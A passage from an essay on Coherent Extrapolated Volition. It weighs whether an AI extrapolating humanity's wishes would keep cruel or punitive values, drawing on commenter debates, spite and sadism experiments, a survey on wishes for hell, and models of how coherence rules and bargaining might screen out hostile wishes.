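One commenter objected that the second Hitler makes a plain mistake. If he hated Jews because he thought they were behind a conspiracy, his hatred was only a means to stopping the conspiracy, and nobody benefits from turning a means into a permanent end. This is true, but Hitler could avoid the mistake only if he could tell which of his aims were means. Before he learns the history, he may sincerely think he hates Jews for what they are, and he would then have a reason to protect the hatred.

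Another commenter argued that learning and self-modification can't come in different orders, because learning itself changes the self. For example, a person who gets food poisoning from a favourite dish may stop finding it delicious. On this view, a Hitler who locks in his ideals has refused to learn, so nobody has extrapolated his volition. CEV gives this reply some support, because "knew more" is part of the procedure and Hitler can't opt out of it. Carlsmith makes the more general point that some people would close off inquiry early and settle into permanent ignorance if they could. Forcing the full truth on their idealised selves would prevent that, but it would also override their own wishes about how to reflect.

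The writer answered that people can change in ways that don't depend on new facts. Most people dislike beer at first, and some come to enjoy it by persisting. Someone who never persists doesn't miss it. Both attitudes may be stable, and which one a person has depends on their history. Good and evil might also be acquired tastes. A Hitler who knew everything might still enjoy feeling superior to someone, even after his original reasons had gone. The commenter replied that superiority is a claim about the world, and that Hitler could ask himself whether he really was superior.

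This would work if the pleasure depended on believing the claim. It would do less against someone who simply liked to see others humbled and had never thought he was better than them.

### Would people lock in their values?

Several commenters thought the second Hitler unrealistic. One called making oneself unable to change one's mind "a very weird move" and didn't think most people would do it. With a superintelligence to consult, people would surely ask its opinion before altering themselves permanently. Another thought an enhanced person would find better methods than crudely forcing themselves to believe something whether or not it was true.

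The writer could imagine religious people locking in their beliefs so that they never lost their faith, and wanted a milder safeguard personally. If the future turned out to be full of torture chambers, the writer would want to return to their present state of mind and work out what had gone wrong. A later self might have to persuade the present one before removing the safeguard. The danger could come from one large mistake, or from thousands of small changes that each seemed reasonable but slowly turned a decent person into a psychopath who was happy with the result.

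This is a sensible precaution, but a sadist could use the same safeguard just as well to avoid becoming kind, and his present self would judge whether the change had been a mistake. The commenters may be right that few people would fix their values permanently, but those with the most reason to do so are people who see the loss of their hatred as a disaster, such as a zealot who dreads apostasy.

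### Every order at once

One commenter gave a different reply, accepting that order matters but denying that this is a problem for CEV. The AI doesn't have to choose one path for Hitler, because Yudkowsky's procedure considers all the ways his volition might develop. If some paths end in hatred and others don't, Hitler's extrapolated volition has a wide spread, and the AI looks for what the outcomes have in common. The commenter acknowledged that the 2004 essay does not properly explain how much weight each path should get.

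The choice of weights could decide the result, even if the facts about the person stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI models ten paths for Hitler. He loses his hatred on the eight where he gains knowledge first and keeps it on the two where he gains self-control first. With equal weights, the hatred gets 20 per cent of the total. If the AI favours the path that Hitler would choose now, and he would choose self-control first, the hatred may get nearly all the weight. If it favours the path that he would choose after learning the truth, the hatred may get almost none.

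Even the number of paths depends partly on how the AI describes them. If it groups them by whether knowledge or self-control comes first and gives each group equal weight, the hatred's share rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

One participant in the Habryka discussion thought that each person should settle such questions for themselves, rather than leaving them to the designers. For example, someone might like heat in their mouth without realising that chilli and hot soup produce it in different ways. Once they understand this, they may value spiciness, warmth, both or neither. They might also give a percentage to each possible extrapolation of their wishes.

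Asking the person how to weigh the different paths of reflection works for soup, but the person who answers must already be at some stage of reflection. A Hitler who hasn't yet learned the truth and one who has could choose different weights, so the AI would still have to decide which of them to ask. Carlsmith also points out that a person's choice of procedure could depend on the weather, breakfast or which books they had read. He allows that the paths may converge anyway, or at least agree about a good deal. If almost every path removes a hatred that depends on false history, the weights hardly matter for that hatred, but they matter much more for a taste for cruelty that only some paths preserve.

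In the discussion of *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, one participant had found no convincing argument that extrapolated values are unique, stable or shared by all humans. They would have the AI use people's present values to decide which future values to encourage, though they conceded that this had many drawbacks. One is that present values include hatreds that learning the truth would remove.

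### How many people would stay cruel?

The May 2026 post estimates, by its own account very roughly, that between 5 and 50 per cent of people would still value the suffering of others for its own sake. It offers no data for this, only an impression that the world is quite dark and that people settle into self-reinforcing patterns of good or bad character. In the post's view, good people wish to stay good and might use new powers to become better, while callous people would see no reason to become caring.

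The point about callousness is stronger than the percentage. It applies the Humean argument to ordinary people who don't want anyone to suffer but don't want to become kinder either. A participant in the Habryka discussion similarly saw no reason to expect an indifferent psychopath to start caring just by becoming better informed and more intelligent. But indifference is not a wish for suffering, so callous people should not count towards the 5 to 50 per cent unless they also enjoy or value cruelty.

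One commenter replied that callous people would at least want to go on living and thinking new thoughts. As habits formed under pressure and scarcity faded, they might become less angry and defensive, and some might begin to care by accident. The commenter guessed that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy when nobody is putting pressure on them, and put the risk at about 10 per cent for whoever ends up ruling the world, because psychopaths seek power. The lower guess is the relevant one for CEV, which includes everyone, and it would still mean about 80 million people.

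The commenter who estimated that under 5 per cent of people would want large-scale suffering also doubted that the share wanting even limited revenge on known enemies would reach the writer's range. This commenter thought that most religious and political hatreds depend on claims about the world and would disappear with knowledge, and that the world would look very different if more people wanted mass suffering. That last argument is weak evidence about extrapolated wishes, since people may now refrain from cruelty only for lack of power or fear of the consequences. All these percentages are guesses, and they count different things. Someone could consistently believe that 10 per cent of people would want revenge on a particular enemy, that 2 per cent would want suffering on a large scale, and that 1 per cent have more sadism than empathy.

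It also matters how the writer classifies people who believe in punishment. A commenter asked whether people who value justice for its own sake were "monsters" if justice involved some suffering, and thought the label would be wrong even if one disagreed with them. The writer agreed that it seems completely fair for people who hurt others to be hurt in proportion, but called it monstrous to tempt someone with an apple and then make all of that person's descendants suffer for it. The writer saw a grey area between these cases but did not think it would change the argument much.

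The percentage of people whose malice would survive reflection could depend greatly on whether wanting proportionate punishment counts as malice, because many ordinary people may believe in such punishment and keep that belief after long reflection. If they want it for its own sake, this is still a punitive preference, but unlike a sadist's wish, it has a limit. They would not want a thief punished beyond a fair sentence, or an innocent person punished at all. The wish for unbelievers to suffer eternal torment has no such limit, even if the believer also calls it justice.

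## What studies show about cruelty, punishment and changes of mind

The people who guessed that 1, 5 or 50 per cent of humanity would stay cruel after long reflection had no data. Nobody can yet observe an extrapolated volition, but economists and psychologists have observed what people do when they can hurt a stranger and gain nothing by it. Many do hurt the stranger, though usually fewer when they have no reason to fear the stranger and can't shift the blame to someone else.

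### Paying to make a stranger poorer

In July 1998, people at Warwick University placed bets in an experimental currency, in groups of four separated by screens. The computer gave two players in each group extra money only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. All four could then pay the equivalent of 2p to 25p for each pound of another player's money they wanted to destroy. Nobody could profit from doing this. Zizzo and Oswald found in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?* (2001) that 62.5 per cent of the 116 players destroyed some of the others' money, and the average player lost nearly half of their earnings.

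The players mostly burned the money of the richest, and those who had received no free money considered whether others deserved theirs. The favoured players seem to have expected others to burn their money and retaliated in advance. Much of the burning was therefore a protest against an unfair gift, and someone with that motive would have no reason to burn a fair one. This makes the experiment weaker evidence of spite than it appears from its headline figure.

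*The pleasure of being nasty*, a 2008 working paper by Abbink and Sadrieh, introduced the "joy-of-destruction" game, which removes unfairness as a motive for harming someone. Two players receive money on equal terms, and each decides how much of the other's to destroy. In one version, the computer also destroyed money at random, so a player could pass off an attack as bad luck. Players destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of these hidden decisions. The rate was only 8.5 per cent when the victim could see who was responsible, according to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of such games by Jeon and Mago (2026).

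Other experimenters have found much the same. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. People destroyed someone else's earnings in about 30 per cent of cases, and on average took a fifth of what they could have. The analysis showed no sign that any tendency to publish shocking results had inflated these figures.

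These numbers would be strong evidence that ill will isn't rare if players destroyed money only because they wanted someone to lose it. But players may have other reasons, and later experiments have tried to remove them.

### Taking away the fear and the cover

When two players can hurt each other, a peaceful person may attack because they expect the other to attack. Jeon and Mago describe a one-round game by Abbink and Herrmann in which players could destroy their partner's money. More than half of those who did so when the loss could be blamed on chance expected their partner to do the same to them. Abbink and de Haan tested this fear directly with a game in which a player could pay to wipe out the other's savings, which also made revenge impossible. In some pairs both players had this power, and in others only one did. Simunovic and colleagues ran a simpler version of the same comparison.

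Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024), in *Nastiness in Groups*, looked at responsibility instead. Players could pay a small sum to destroy a larger amount of a partner's money, and said what they would do if the partner destroyed none of theirs. Some players decided alone. Others belonged to an anonymous group of three, in which the computer picked one member's decision at random and nobody learned whose it was. The researchers ran the study first with 795 Slovak students and then with 4,243 Slovak adults, whom a survey company selected to resemble the country's population.

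| Experiment | Rate of harm with a threat or cover | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink and Sadrieh | Almost 40% when players could hide behind chance | 8.5% in the open |
| Abbink and Herrmann | 25.8% when players could hide behind chance | 10% in the open |
| Abbink and de Haan | 77.8% when both players could strike | 0% when the other player was powerless |
| Simunovic and colleagues | About half when both players could strike | 4% when the other player was powerless |
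| Bauer and colleagues, students | 13% under cover of a group | 4% alone |
| Bauer and colleagues, adults | 21% under cover of a group | 13% alone |

The two experiments on fear support the hopeful side of the dispute, because nearly all the harm in them came from fear of a stranger. That fear is a belief about what the stranger will do, and the "knew more" condition would correct it if it were false.

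The rate did not fall as far in other one-sided games. Jeon and Mago report that 15.5 per cent of players in an experiment by Kessler and colleagues harmed a partner who could do nothing to them. In an experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, about 11 per cent of more than 400 Americans cut the income of a stranger they knew nothing about. Cost may explain part of the difference. Harming the other player was expensive in Abbink and de Haan's game and free in Chowdhury's, and Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroy less often when they have to pay for it.

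Boredom and the lack of a kinder option also raise measured rates of spite. Bauer and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 3,349 adults, in which players could help as well as harm a passive partner. Destruction was generally lower than in the standard game, and the researchers advise caution about the high rates found when players can only do harm. Similarly, *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* reports that earlier experiments put spite at between 10 and 40 per cent, but seldom made it costly or offered kindness as an alternative. According to Jeon and Mago, Müller and colleagues cut destruction substantially by giving players another activity, and almost to zero by describing the money as the group's common property.

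That leaves between none and about 15 per cent of people who will do a small, pointless harm to a harmless stranger. This range includes the guesses of 1 and 5 per cent, and no experiment that removed fear produced a figure near 50 per cent. But it includes people who would take a few coins today, which is very different from wanting anyone to suffer.

### All or nothing

How far a spiteful person would go matters as much to CEV as how many spiteful people there are. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous strangers at no cost to themselves, in a way the victims could not recognise as spite. Most people behaved consistently from round to round, and most either did no harm or did as much as the rules allowed.

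Habryka thinks concern for others lies on a spectrum, and hopes that hostile wishes would take up only a small part of a very large future. This experiment gives some reason to doubt both, at least for spite. If moderate spite were typical, most spiteful players would have taken a little and stopped. Their consistency also suggests a settled disposition more than a passing mood. However, players could do very little harm, and people who take all of a stranger's small winnings might be appalled at the chance to ruin the stranger's life. We would need an experiment with rising stakes to find out where they stop.

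### Pleasure in the harm itself

Money games measure spite better than sadism, since a player who loses a few coins hardly suffers. The best-known laboratory study of ordinary sadism, by Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, used insects. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain*, 71 participants chose among four unpleasant jobs. About a third chose to clean toilets and an eighth chose a test of pain tolerance. The rest split evenly between helping someone else kill bugs and killing bugs themselves by dropping them into a grinder and forcing down the cover. A hidden barrier in the machine kept the bugs safe.

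The 26.8 per cent of participants who chose to kill bugs had the highest scores on a questionnaire about sadistic impulses, even after the researchers allowed for fear of bugs, sensitivity to disgust and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Bug killers with high sadism scores also enjoyed their task more than people who had chosen a different one.

The study is good evidence that sadism is a distinct trait that some ordinary people have, but weak evidence of how many have it. Only 19 participants chose to kill bugs, so chance alone could put the estimate off by about ten percentage points in either direction. They were also choosing among four unpleasant jobs, and someone might prefer killing bugs to cleaning toilets without enjoying either. In March 2025, PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* reported on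 a newer experiment that measured enjoyment more directly. Only 11 per cent of participants felt more pleasure after grinding bugs, and 20 per cent did after blasting another person with noise.

These figures are only weak evidence against Habryka's belief that active cruelty is extremely rare, because he was talking about a taste for torture, and many people who cheerfully squash insects would never hurt a dog. The figures do support Byrnes's reply that people range from caring about others' suffering, through indifference, to enjoying it. Enjoying cruelty is also different from approving of it. A man who enjoys giving the noise blast may be ashamed an hour later, and his shame is more relevant to the phrase "more the people we wished we were" than his enjoyment is.

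### The same game in sixteen cities

A person's readiness to harm also depends on where they live. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), 1,120 students in 16 cities played a game about sharing in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every member received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project, which paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token put in. Each member ended the round with 32 tokens if everyone gave everything, but only 20 if everyone gave nothing. Yet a player always earned more by keeping their own tokens, whatever the others did.

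In one version, players saw what the others had given and could then spend a token to take three away from any of them. Students in every city punished freeloaders about equally hard. In some cities, students also punished people who had given at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Muscat and Athens, and in some places generous players were punished as much as freeloaders. Cooperation was lower where such punishment was more common.

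Revenge explains part of the antisocial punishment. Players could not see who had punished them, but those who had just lost tokens this way were more likely to punish generous players, who were also the most likely to have punished them for giving too little. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation.

The students were of similar age and class in every city, so the large differences suggest that much of this hostility comes from the surrounding society. Poverty and war seem to matter too. Jeon and Mago describe a field experiment by Prediger and colleagues with herders in southern Namibia, who shared a culture but lived on land of different quality. On poor land, 40 per cent paid to reduce another person's income, compared with 23.3 per cent on better land. Among herders who did not expect their partner to harm them,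 the rates were still 22 and 7 per cent, so fear of being attacked does not explain the whole gap.

This supports the hope that some cruelty would fade in a future without scarcity, though the 7 per cent on better land shows that some might remain. Habits can also outlast the conditions that produced them. The civil war in the Indonesian province of Aceh ended in 2005, but Chuah and colleagues, cited in the same review, found that people who had lived through conflict were more destructive, especially towards the other ethnic group. So when the AI models people growing up, the company it gives them could affect ordinary spite as well as zealotry.

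### Do people disown the wish?

Yudkowsky's Fred loses his hatred because part of him already objects to it. Some of the students who destroyed money when deciding in a group may resemble him. Their partners were anonymous whether they decided alone or in a group, so they did not risk a partner's revenge in either case. The main difference was that group members could tell themselves the outcome was not really their doing. Bauer and colleagues think that people hold back when alone because they do not want to see themselves as nasty. If so, roughly 9 per cent of the students were inclined to destroy money but unwilling to do it when they were plainly responsible.

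That modestly supports Yudkowsky, because a person who dislikes seeing themselves as nasty has a standard that extrapolation could strengthen. But they may care more about their self-image than about the victim. Someone who only wants to avoid feeling guilty could do so by losing the guilt instead of the spite. The 4 per cent who destroyed a harmless partner's money when acting alone lacked even this restraint, at least for small sums.

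Bauer and colleagues also had groups of three students discuss the choice and agree on a decision. Destruction fell to 2 per cent, from 13 per cent when group members decided separately and in secret. Of the few groups in which at least two members had earlier chosen to destroy, 89 per cent decided against it. People who wanted to do harm were bad at persuading others, and others sometimes persuaded them.

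This is one of the more encouraging findings for the idea that people would improve by arguing together, but the same experiment suggests that discussion reduced spite because spite cost money. In a second game, the students could gain money by betraying a cooperative partner, and discussion raised the betrayal rate from 46 to 55 per cent. Discussion made the groups better at pursuing their own earnings, and it might do nothing to reduce spite when spite is free.

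Peers can also make people behave worse. In another study that Jeon and Mago cover, Bauer and colleagues found that adolescents in eastern Slovakia copied destructive classmates more than twice as readily when the victim was Roma as when the victim was from their own ethnic group. When their peers behaved peacefully, the discrimination almost disappeared.

### How many people want a hell?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The survey gives some idea of how common people like Ruthenis's zealot might be. Respondents said how far they agreed that, if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish everyone who is evil with extreme suffering forever.

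Many people click through online surveys without thinking, so the researchers kept only the 1,084 respondents who passed checks on attention, honesty and consistency. Respondents counted as seriously in favour only if they agreed with the statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. Between 11 and 14 per cent met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent did in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia.

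The Chinese result is the hardest to reconcile with the hopeful view. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, so the wish for a hell is common even where few people believe in one. If that is right, an AI could not count on removing the wish by correcting people's beliefs about God. More than half of all respondents thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7 per cent or more.

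The answers may not reflect what people would do. Some respondents probably read the question as asking whether they disapproved of evil. Others may see hell as a deterrent, which a world without crime would not need. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed with the statement about creating hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "forever", and only 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. Pakistan's sample was also the least reliable, since only 13 per cent of respondents passed the initial checks.

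People who wanted hell also tended to score higher on a test of sadism, but the correlation was only 0.25, so differences in sadism would account for about 6 per cent of the variation in the answers. The correlations with fanatical attitudes, such as thinking that some sources of knowledge are always right, were slightly stronger, at between 0.26 and 0.37. Most supporters of eternal punishment are therefore probably not motivated by sadism. They seem to favour punishment because of their idea of justice, which extrapolation would have to change.

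### What facts can change

People can become less willing to punish when they learn facts that bear on guilt. Jeon and Mago describe a large experiment by Takahashi and Tanaka in Japan during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government had asked businesses to close temporarily. Participants gave up some of their own money to reduce donations to shops that had stayed open. When they learned that a shop was following safety rules, or would go bankrupt if it closed, the extra punishment disappeared.

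This is what "knew more" should do, and it took only a sentence or two. But the facts worked by making the shopkeepers look less guilty. A participant could stop punishing these shops and still believe that guilty people deserve to lose something. The experiment therefore supports the hopeful view only for punishment that depends on a mistake about the offender.

Some people also say that facts should not change their minds. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites work by Pennycook and colleagues in which about a fifth of people in Western societies tended to disagree that beliefs should follow evidence. In the World Values Survey, an international poll, more than half of Iranians and more than 90 per cent of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. About 30 per cent of Americans said they would keep their religious beliefs in such a conflict.

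CEV does not depend on anyone agreeing to hear the truth, so these poll answers matter mainly for what they suggest about the kind of person a believer hopes to become. The essay argues that many fanatics may wish to be more devout and unwavering, not more compassionate. A poll about science and religion cannot show how many believers have that wish. Many of the Pakistanis who put religion first may also hope to become more merciful, and may think their religion requires it.

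### A study that would tell more

A laboratory game lasts about an hour and involves small sums and a stranger the player never meets. It may exaggerate malice, because players get bored or curious about what a button does, or hide it, because they know researchers are recording their choices. Neither the games nor a short briefing comes close to full knowledge and long thought, in which people would learn about their victims' whole lives and reconsider their beliefs about guilt.

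Still, evidence that a hostile wish can change is more informative than evidence that it persists. If a few facts or a short conversation can remove the wish, it was probably not reflectively stable. A wish that survives the same conversation might still disappear after a year or a century.

A better study would begin with people whose hostile wishes are as free as possible of fear and grievance. Researchers could repeatedly let a large sample choose between taking money from a stranger who could not retaliate, giving the stranger money, and doing something else if they got bored. They would select those who chose harm nearly every time, and add people who had asked for eternal punishment in two surveys several months apart. If 5 per cent of people qualified, they would have to screen 20,000 to find 1,000.

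Each participant would then say whether they would take a harmless pill that removed the wish. This would separate people like Carlsmith's Harriet, who wishes she did not want her co-worker to suffer, from people who are proud of their cruelty. Over the next two years, one randomly chosen group would learn a lot about the people they wanted to hurt and about why people do wrong. A second group would spend the same time talking with people of many beliefs, and a third would study something unrelated. Half of the first group could start by practising whichever attitudes they most wanted to strengthen in themselves, to test whether the order of learning and self-control matters as much as it does in the Hitler example. At the end, everyone would make the original choices again, for larger sums, and the researchers would later repay the victims.

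If the wish to hurt others faded mainly in people who would have taken the pill, Yudkowsky's account of Fred would look right, but it would offer little hope for people proud of their cruelty. If the wish also faded in people who had refused the pill, knowledge or company would have changed them more than Humeans expect. If the proud participants knew their victims well after two years and still paid to hurt them, that would be stronger evidence of stable malice than any game with strangers can provide.

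## The case that the need for agreement would screen hostile wishes out

Suppose some people would still want to hurt others after learning every relevant fact and thinking for as long as they liked. Under CEV, the AI would act on this wish only if enough other people shared it, and hardly anyone wants to be a victim. An optimist about CEV can therefore accept that millions of people are incurably cruel and still expect a decent result.

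### How wishes add up

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions, with no strong disagreement to counter it. The volitions must also be neither muddled nor spread out on the point in question.

Coherence increases with the number of people who actively want an outcome and with how much they want it, whether because they feel more strongly or because their philosophy is more settled. It decreases as more people actively oppose the outcome, though muddled opposition counts for less. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one among 60 per cent.

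Yudkowsky gives no formula. If the AI multiplied numbers by strength, each member of the 10 per cent would have to care six times as much as each member of the 60 per cent to produce a draw. In practice, less than six times would be enough, because the majority is muddled and because Yudkowsky thinks coherence should be easier to counter than to create. A draw would therefore stop the AI from acting.

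The AI needs much more agreement for a "yes", which steers everyone into a narrow slice of the possible futures, than for a "no", which usually rules out a narrow slice and leaves people free to choose among the rest. Distance, muddle and spread also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". If people's remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake, the AI should not fill everyone's life with it, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the whole extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

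### A sadistic one per cent

If 1 per cent of humanity wanted the AI to torture everyone else, they would be asking for a "yes" to something very specific, against the strongest objections anyone could have, while their victims would be asking for a "no", which needs the least agreement. If wishes were weighed by multiplying their strength by the number of people who held them, each sadist would have to want the torture 99 times as much as each victim wanted to avoid it just to produce a tie. A commenter on Brian Tomasik's essay *CEV: a utilitarian critique* doubted that people who value the eternal torture of others value it nearly as much as the victims would hate it.

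The rules are less reassuring about fanatics. A zealot has strong feelings and a settled philosophy, so his wish counts for more than the tolerance of a neighbour who can see both sides. And judging by the six-country survey, much more than 1 per cent of people wish for a hell.

Suppose 20 per cent of people want to punish the most wicked 1 per cent, and everyone else is too undecided to matter. The condemned are part of humanity too, so the AI must count their objections. Each of them would have to care 20 times as much as each punisher to balance the two sides. This is easy to believe if the punishment is eternal torment, but less so if it is ten years of harsh treatment. The need for agreement protects best against the worst cruelties, because victims oppose those most strongly.

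### Why hatreds cancel out

A whole nation may share a hatred, which makes hatred a bigger problem than scattered sadists. Yudkowsky answers that hatreds tend to conflict with one another. Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Indians and Pakistanis, so their hostile wishes cancel out. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up, like the photons in a laser.

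The need for agreement can screen out hostile wishes even if nobody loves their enemies. Suppose two hostile nations each contain 30 per cent of humanity, and the other 40 per cent belong to neither. If each nation wants to ruin the other, 30 per cent of people support each wish and at least as many strongly oppose it. A rule that protects both nations benefits each of them, and most outsiders have no reason to object. Each nation might prefer a rule that protected only itself, but the other would not agree to it.

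Hatreds cancel out only if they have different targets. Twenty nations that loathe one another may all despise the same small minority. If 95 per cent of people want something bad to happen to the other 5 per cent, each member of the minority must care 19 times as much to offset the majority. They probably would if the majority wanted them dead, but perhaps not if it wanted to keep them poor and out of sight. People of every creed might also agree that the wicked should suffer, even if they could never agree on who is wicked.

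Cancelling two sides' hatred of each other also leaves their dispute unsettled. According to Arbital, the AI should leave alone any matter on which people's wishes don't cohere, such as which pizza toppings to eat. If it left a border dispute alone, the stronger side might win, unless both sides wanted safety strongly enough that the AI would keep the peace.

Extrapolation may also make agreement harder. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* points out that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way. But if they had to design a universe, one person's paradise would be hell for the others, and extrapolation moves people towards such designs. A commenter replies that the AI would consider what people would want if they expected the same consequences as it did. Their ideologies would then matter mostly where they applied to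 actual lives.

People may disagree even if they adopt the same moral theory. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, imagines two people who both conclude that the best future contains the most pleasure. They could still disagree about which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has ever had. Such disagreement could prevent the AI from doing much good, but it is less of a problem for screening out cruelty, because people who cannot agree on the best future may still agree to rule out the futures that any of them would find terrible.

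### When a small minority should win

A minority could also use these rules to protect others. Arbital's example is animals, which have no vote. The entry argues that even a small part of the population that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should be decisive, because most people, with a superintelligence to provide for them, would gain little from hurting animals. The mechanism would be a parliament in which each delegate has limited influence and can use much of it on a single decision.

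Money works in a similar way. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but could buy most of the coins, because most of their owners would rather have his money.

Suppose that 5 people in every 100 would each spend 40 units of influence to protect animals, and the other 95 would each spend one unit to keep things as they are. The minority wins by 200 to 95. If the others would each spend three units, the minority loses by 285 to 200. The claim that a small minority should be decisive is therefore true only while everyone else places little value on the cruelty. One of Tomasik's commenters expected a friendly AI to supply hamburgers without any animal suffering, which would leave the majority with almost no reason to oppose the minority.

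Even when it wins, the minority has to give up influence over other things it wants. Arbital describes this as fair, because people who do not care about animals might object if the programmers built in protection for animals from the start. The minority also can't bargain unless the majority allows it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a majority could ban the things a minority values most, much as most rich countries now ban MDMA.

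### Why Yudkowsky withdrew the rules

Yudkowsky removed these rules from the starting design before he finished the paper. He realised that he had confused the procedure for working out what humanity wants with the world that people would go on to live in. The rules of coherence might suit that world, but he no longer wanted to impose them at the start.

His reason was that the programmers will make mistakes, and an extrapolated humanity has to be able to replace their design with a better one. If every large change needed near-unanimity, the mistakes could last forever. A requirement to compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it. He therefore preferred to let a sufficiently strong win rewrite the starting design entirely, and would allow the old rules back into that design only if they did not interfere with such a rewrite.

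But inertia protects a threatened minority, because what makes the programmers' mistakes hard to correct would also make it hard for a majority to take away other people's say. Without the rules, a determined 10 per cent can block the other 90 per cent only until the 90 win by a large enough margin, and Yudkowsky does not say how large that is. A sadistic 1 per cent would gain nothing from the change, since they would never win by any margin. The main danger comes from large majorities, including ones that are not especially cruel.

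### Victims who do not exist yet

A hostile wish could still get through if it were covered by a freedom that many people wanted. On Yudkowsky's imagined planet, only a fifth of people care about being nice, and the other 80 per cent vote to let people do anything with their computing power. Most of those voters may only want nobody to interfere with their own computers, not to torture the minds they could create. The sadistic 1 per cent could never have got permission to torture living people, but the same vote lets them create and torture as many minds as they want.

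The withdrawn rules might not have stopped this. If each side's weight were its number of people multiplied by how strongly they felt, the kind 20 per cent would have to care more than four times as much about created minds as the others care about their freedom. They might well do so, and a ban on torture looks like a "no", but the majority could describe its own wish as a "no" to interference. If the two sides cancelled out and the AI did nothing, anyone who already had computing power could use it as they liked, which is what the majority wanted.

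Yudkowsky says that the majority could then go further and exclude the 20 per cent who are kind from the count, or make sure that they too grew into selfish people. He refuses to forbid this in the starting design because an extra rule would add complexity and might prohibit something that made more sense than the programmers realised. A questioner, Christian Rovner, said that such outcomes made him very uncomfortable but he could not say why. Yudkowsky attributed this to a belief that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks, and added that the AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", because the only test of a correct answer is what humanity would want.

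One solution would be to count the created minds themselves, but which minds will exist depends on what the AI decides. A commenter on Tomasik's essay also pointed out that people who copied themselves fastest could dominate the count. Arbital's proposal is to count only people now alive, partly because this is a simple line that people can agree on. Animals, aliens and the dead cannot withdraw their support from the project, and living people can still decide to protect them. This makes political sense, but it protects created minds only through the concern of people who already exist, which is not enough on the planet where only a fifth of people are nice.

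Arbital describes a harsher case, in which 90 per cent of people are "selfish bastards" whom no better extrapolation would reform. It stipulates that they would gain so much from being "God-Emperors", free to create artificial people and hurt them, that they would outweigh even a strong minority in a parliament. The kind 10 per cent would prevail only if each of them cared more than nine times as much as each would-be emperor, and by assumption they do not.

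The entry then considers what reason the kind minority would have to give everyone an equal say if they were building the AI. Being fair to the 90 per cent would be unfair to the artificial people. The majority could not withdraw its support, because in this case it never gave any. And the builders could not tell themselves that they were deferring to a wiser process, since the result would be worse by their own standards. Arbital's answer is to check the result in three stages and leave the way wishes are added up unchanged.

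### Everyone or one person

Even someone who expects many people to stay cruel might feel safer if the AI extrapolated everyone's values. Callous people mostly want things for themselves and may not mind what happens elsewhere. A few kind people, who want good things for strangers, could then secure decent treatment for everybody while the rest gave up little. If the AI extrapolated only one callous person's values, there would be no kind person to ask for this.

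Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a reason to think that even weak kindness could outweigh self-interest. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with copies of themselves or with something they all value, such as happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so acting alone, each would choose copies. But if they all agreed to switch, each would give up one galaxy of copies and get a million galaxies of the shared good, which they value a thousand times as much as what they gave up. A single owner of all million galaxies would have nobody to trade with and would choose copies.

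Private cruelties could disappear in the same bargain, because one person's victims are of no use to another. This would require something to stop people from keeping their own galaxies while others contribute theirs to the shared good, and the shared good would have to be actually good. Forethought acknowledges that people might instead join together to punish wrongdoers excessively, or neglect minds unlike their own.

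Callous people must also be easy to satisfy. In a toy model in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, most people care about the Milky Way and little about anything beyond it. Rare altruists who want flourishing life everywhere can therefore get distant galaxies by giving up little in return, and they compete only with "rivals" who want the same galaxies for something else. If 1 person in 10,000 is an altruist and 1 in 10,000 is a rival, the altruists get about half of those galaxies. If more than a tenth of people are rivals, a few altruists make little difference.

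If the rivals were sadists who wanted those galaxies as places to hurt their victims, they would get half of deep space in this auction. Requiring agreement could do better than a market, because the altruists' strong objection could stop the sadists from using any galaxy that way.

Forethought also considers "destroyers", who would wreck the future if they could, and guesses that they make up between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 people, which would be 80 to 800,000 people worldwide. In its model, increasing the number of powerful people helps only up to about 10,000, after which the risk of including a destroyer outweighs the benefits. But this assumes that one destroyer would have the power to wreck the future alone. CEV would include every living destroyer without giving any of them that power, unless the AI's way of combining people's wishes, including the bargaining baseline, did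 so indirectly.

The table compares extrapolating everyone with extrapolating one person drawn by lot, in four imaginary populations.

| Population | One person drawn by lot | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
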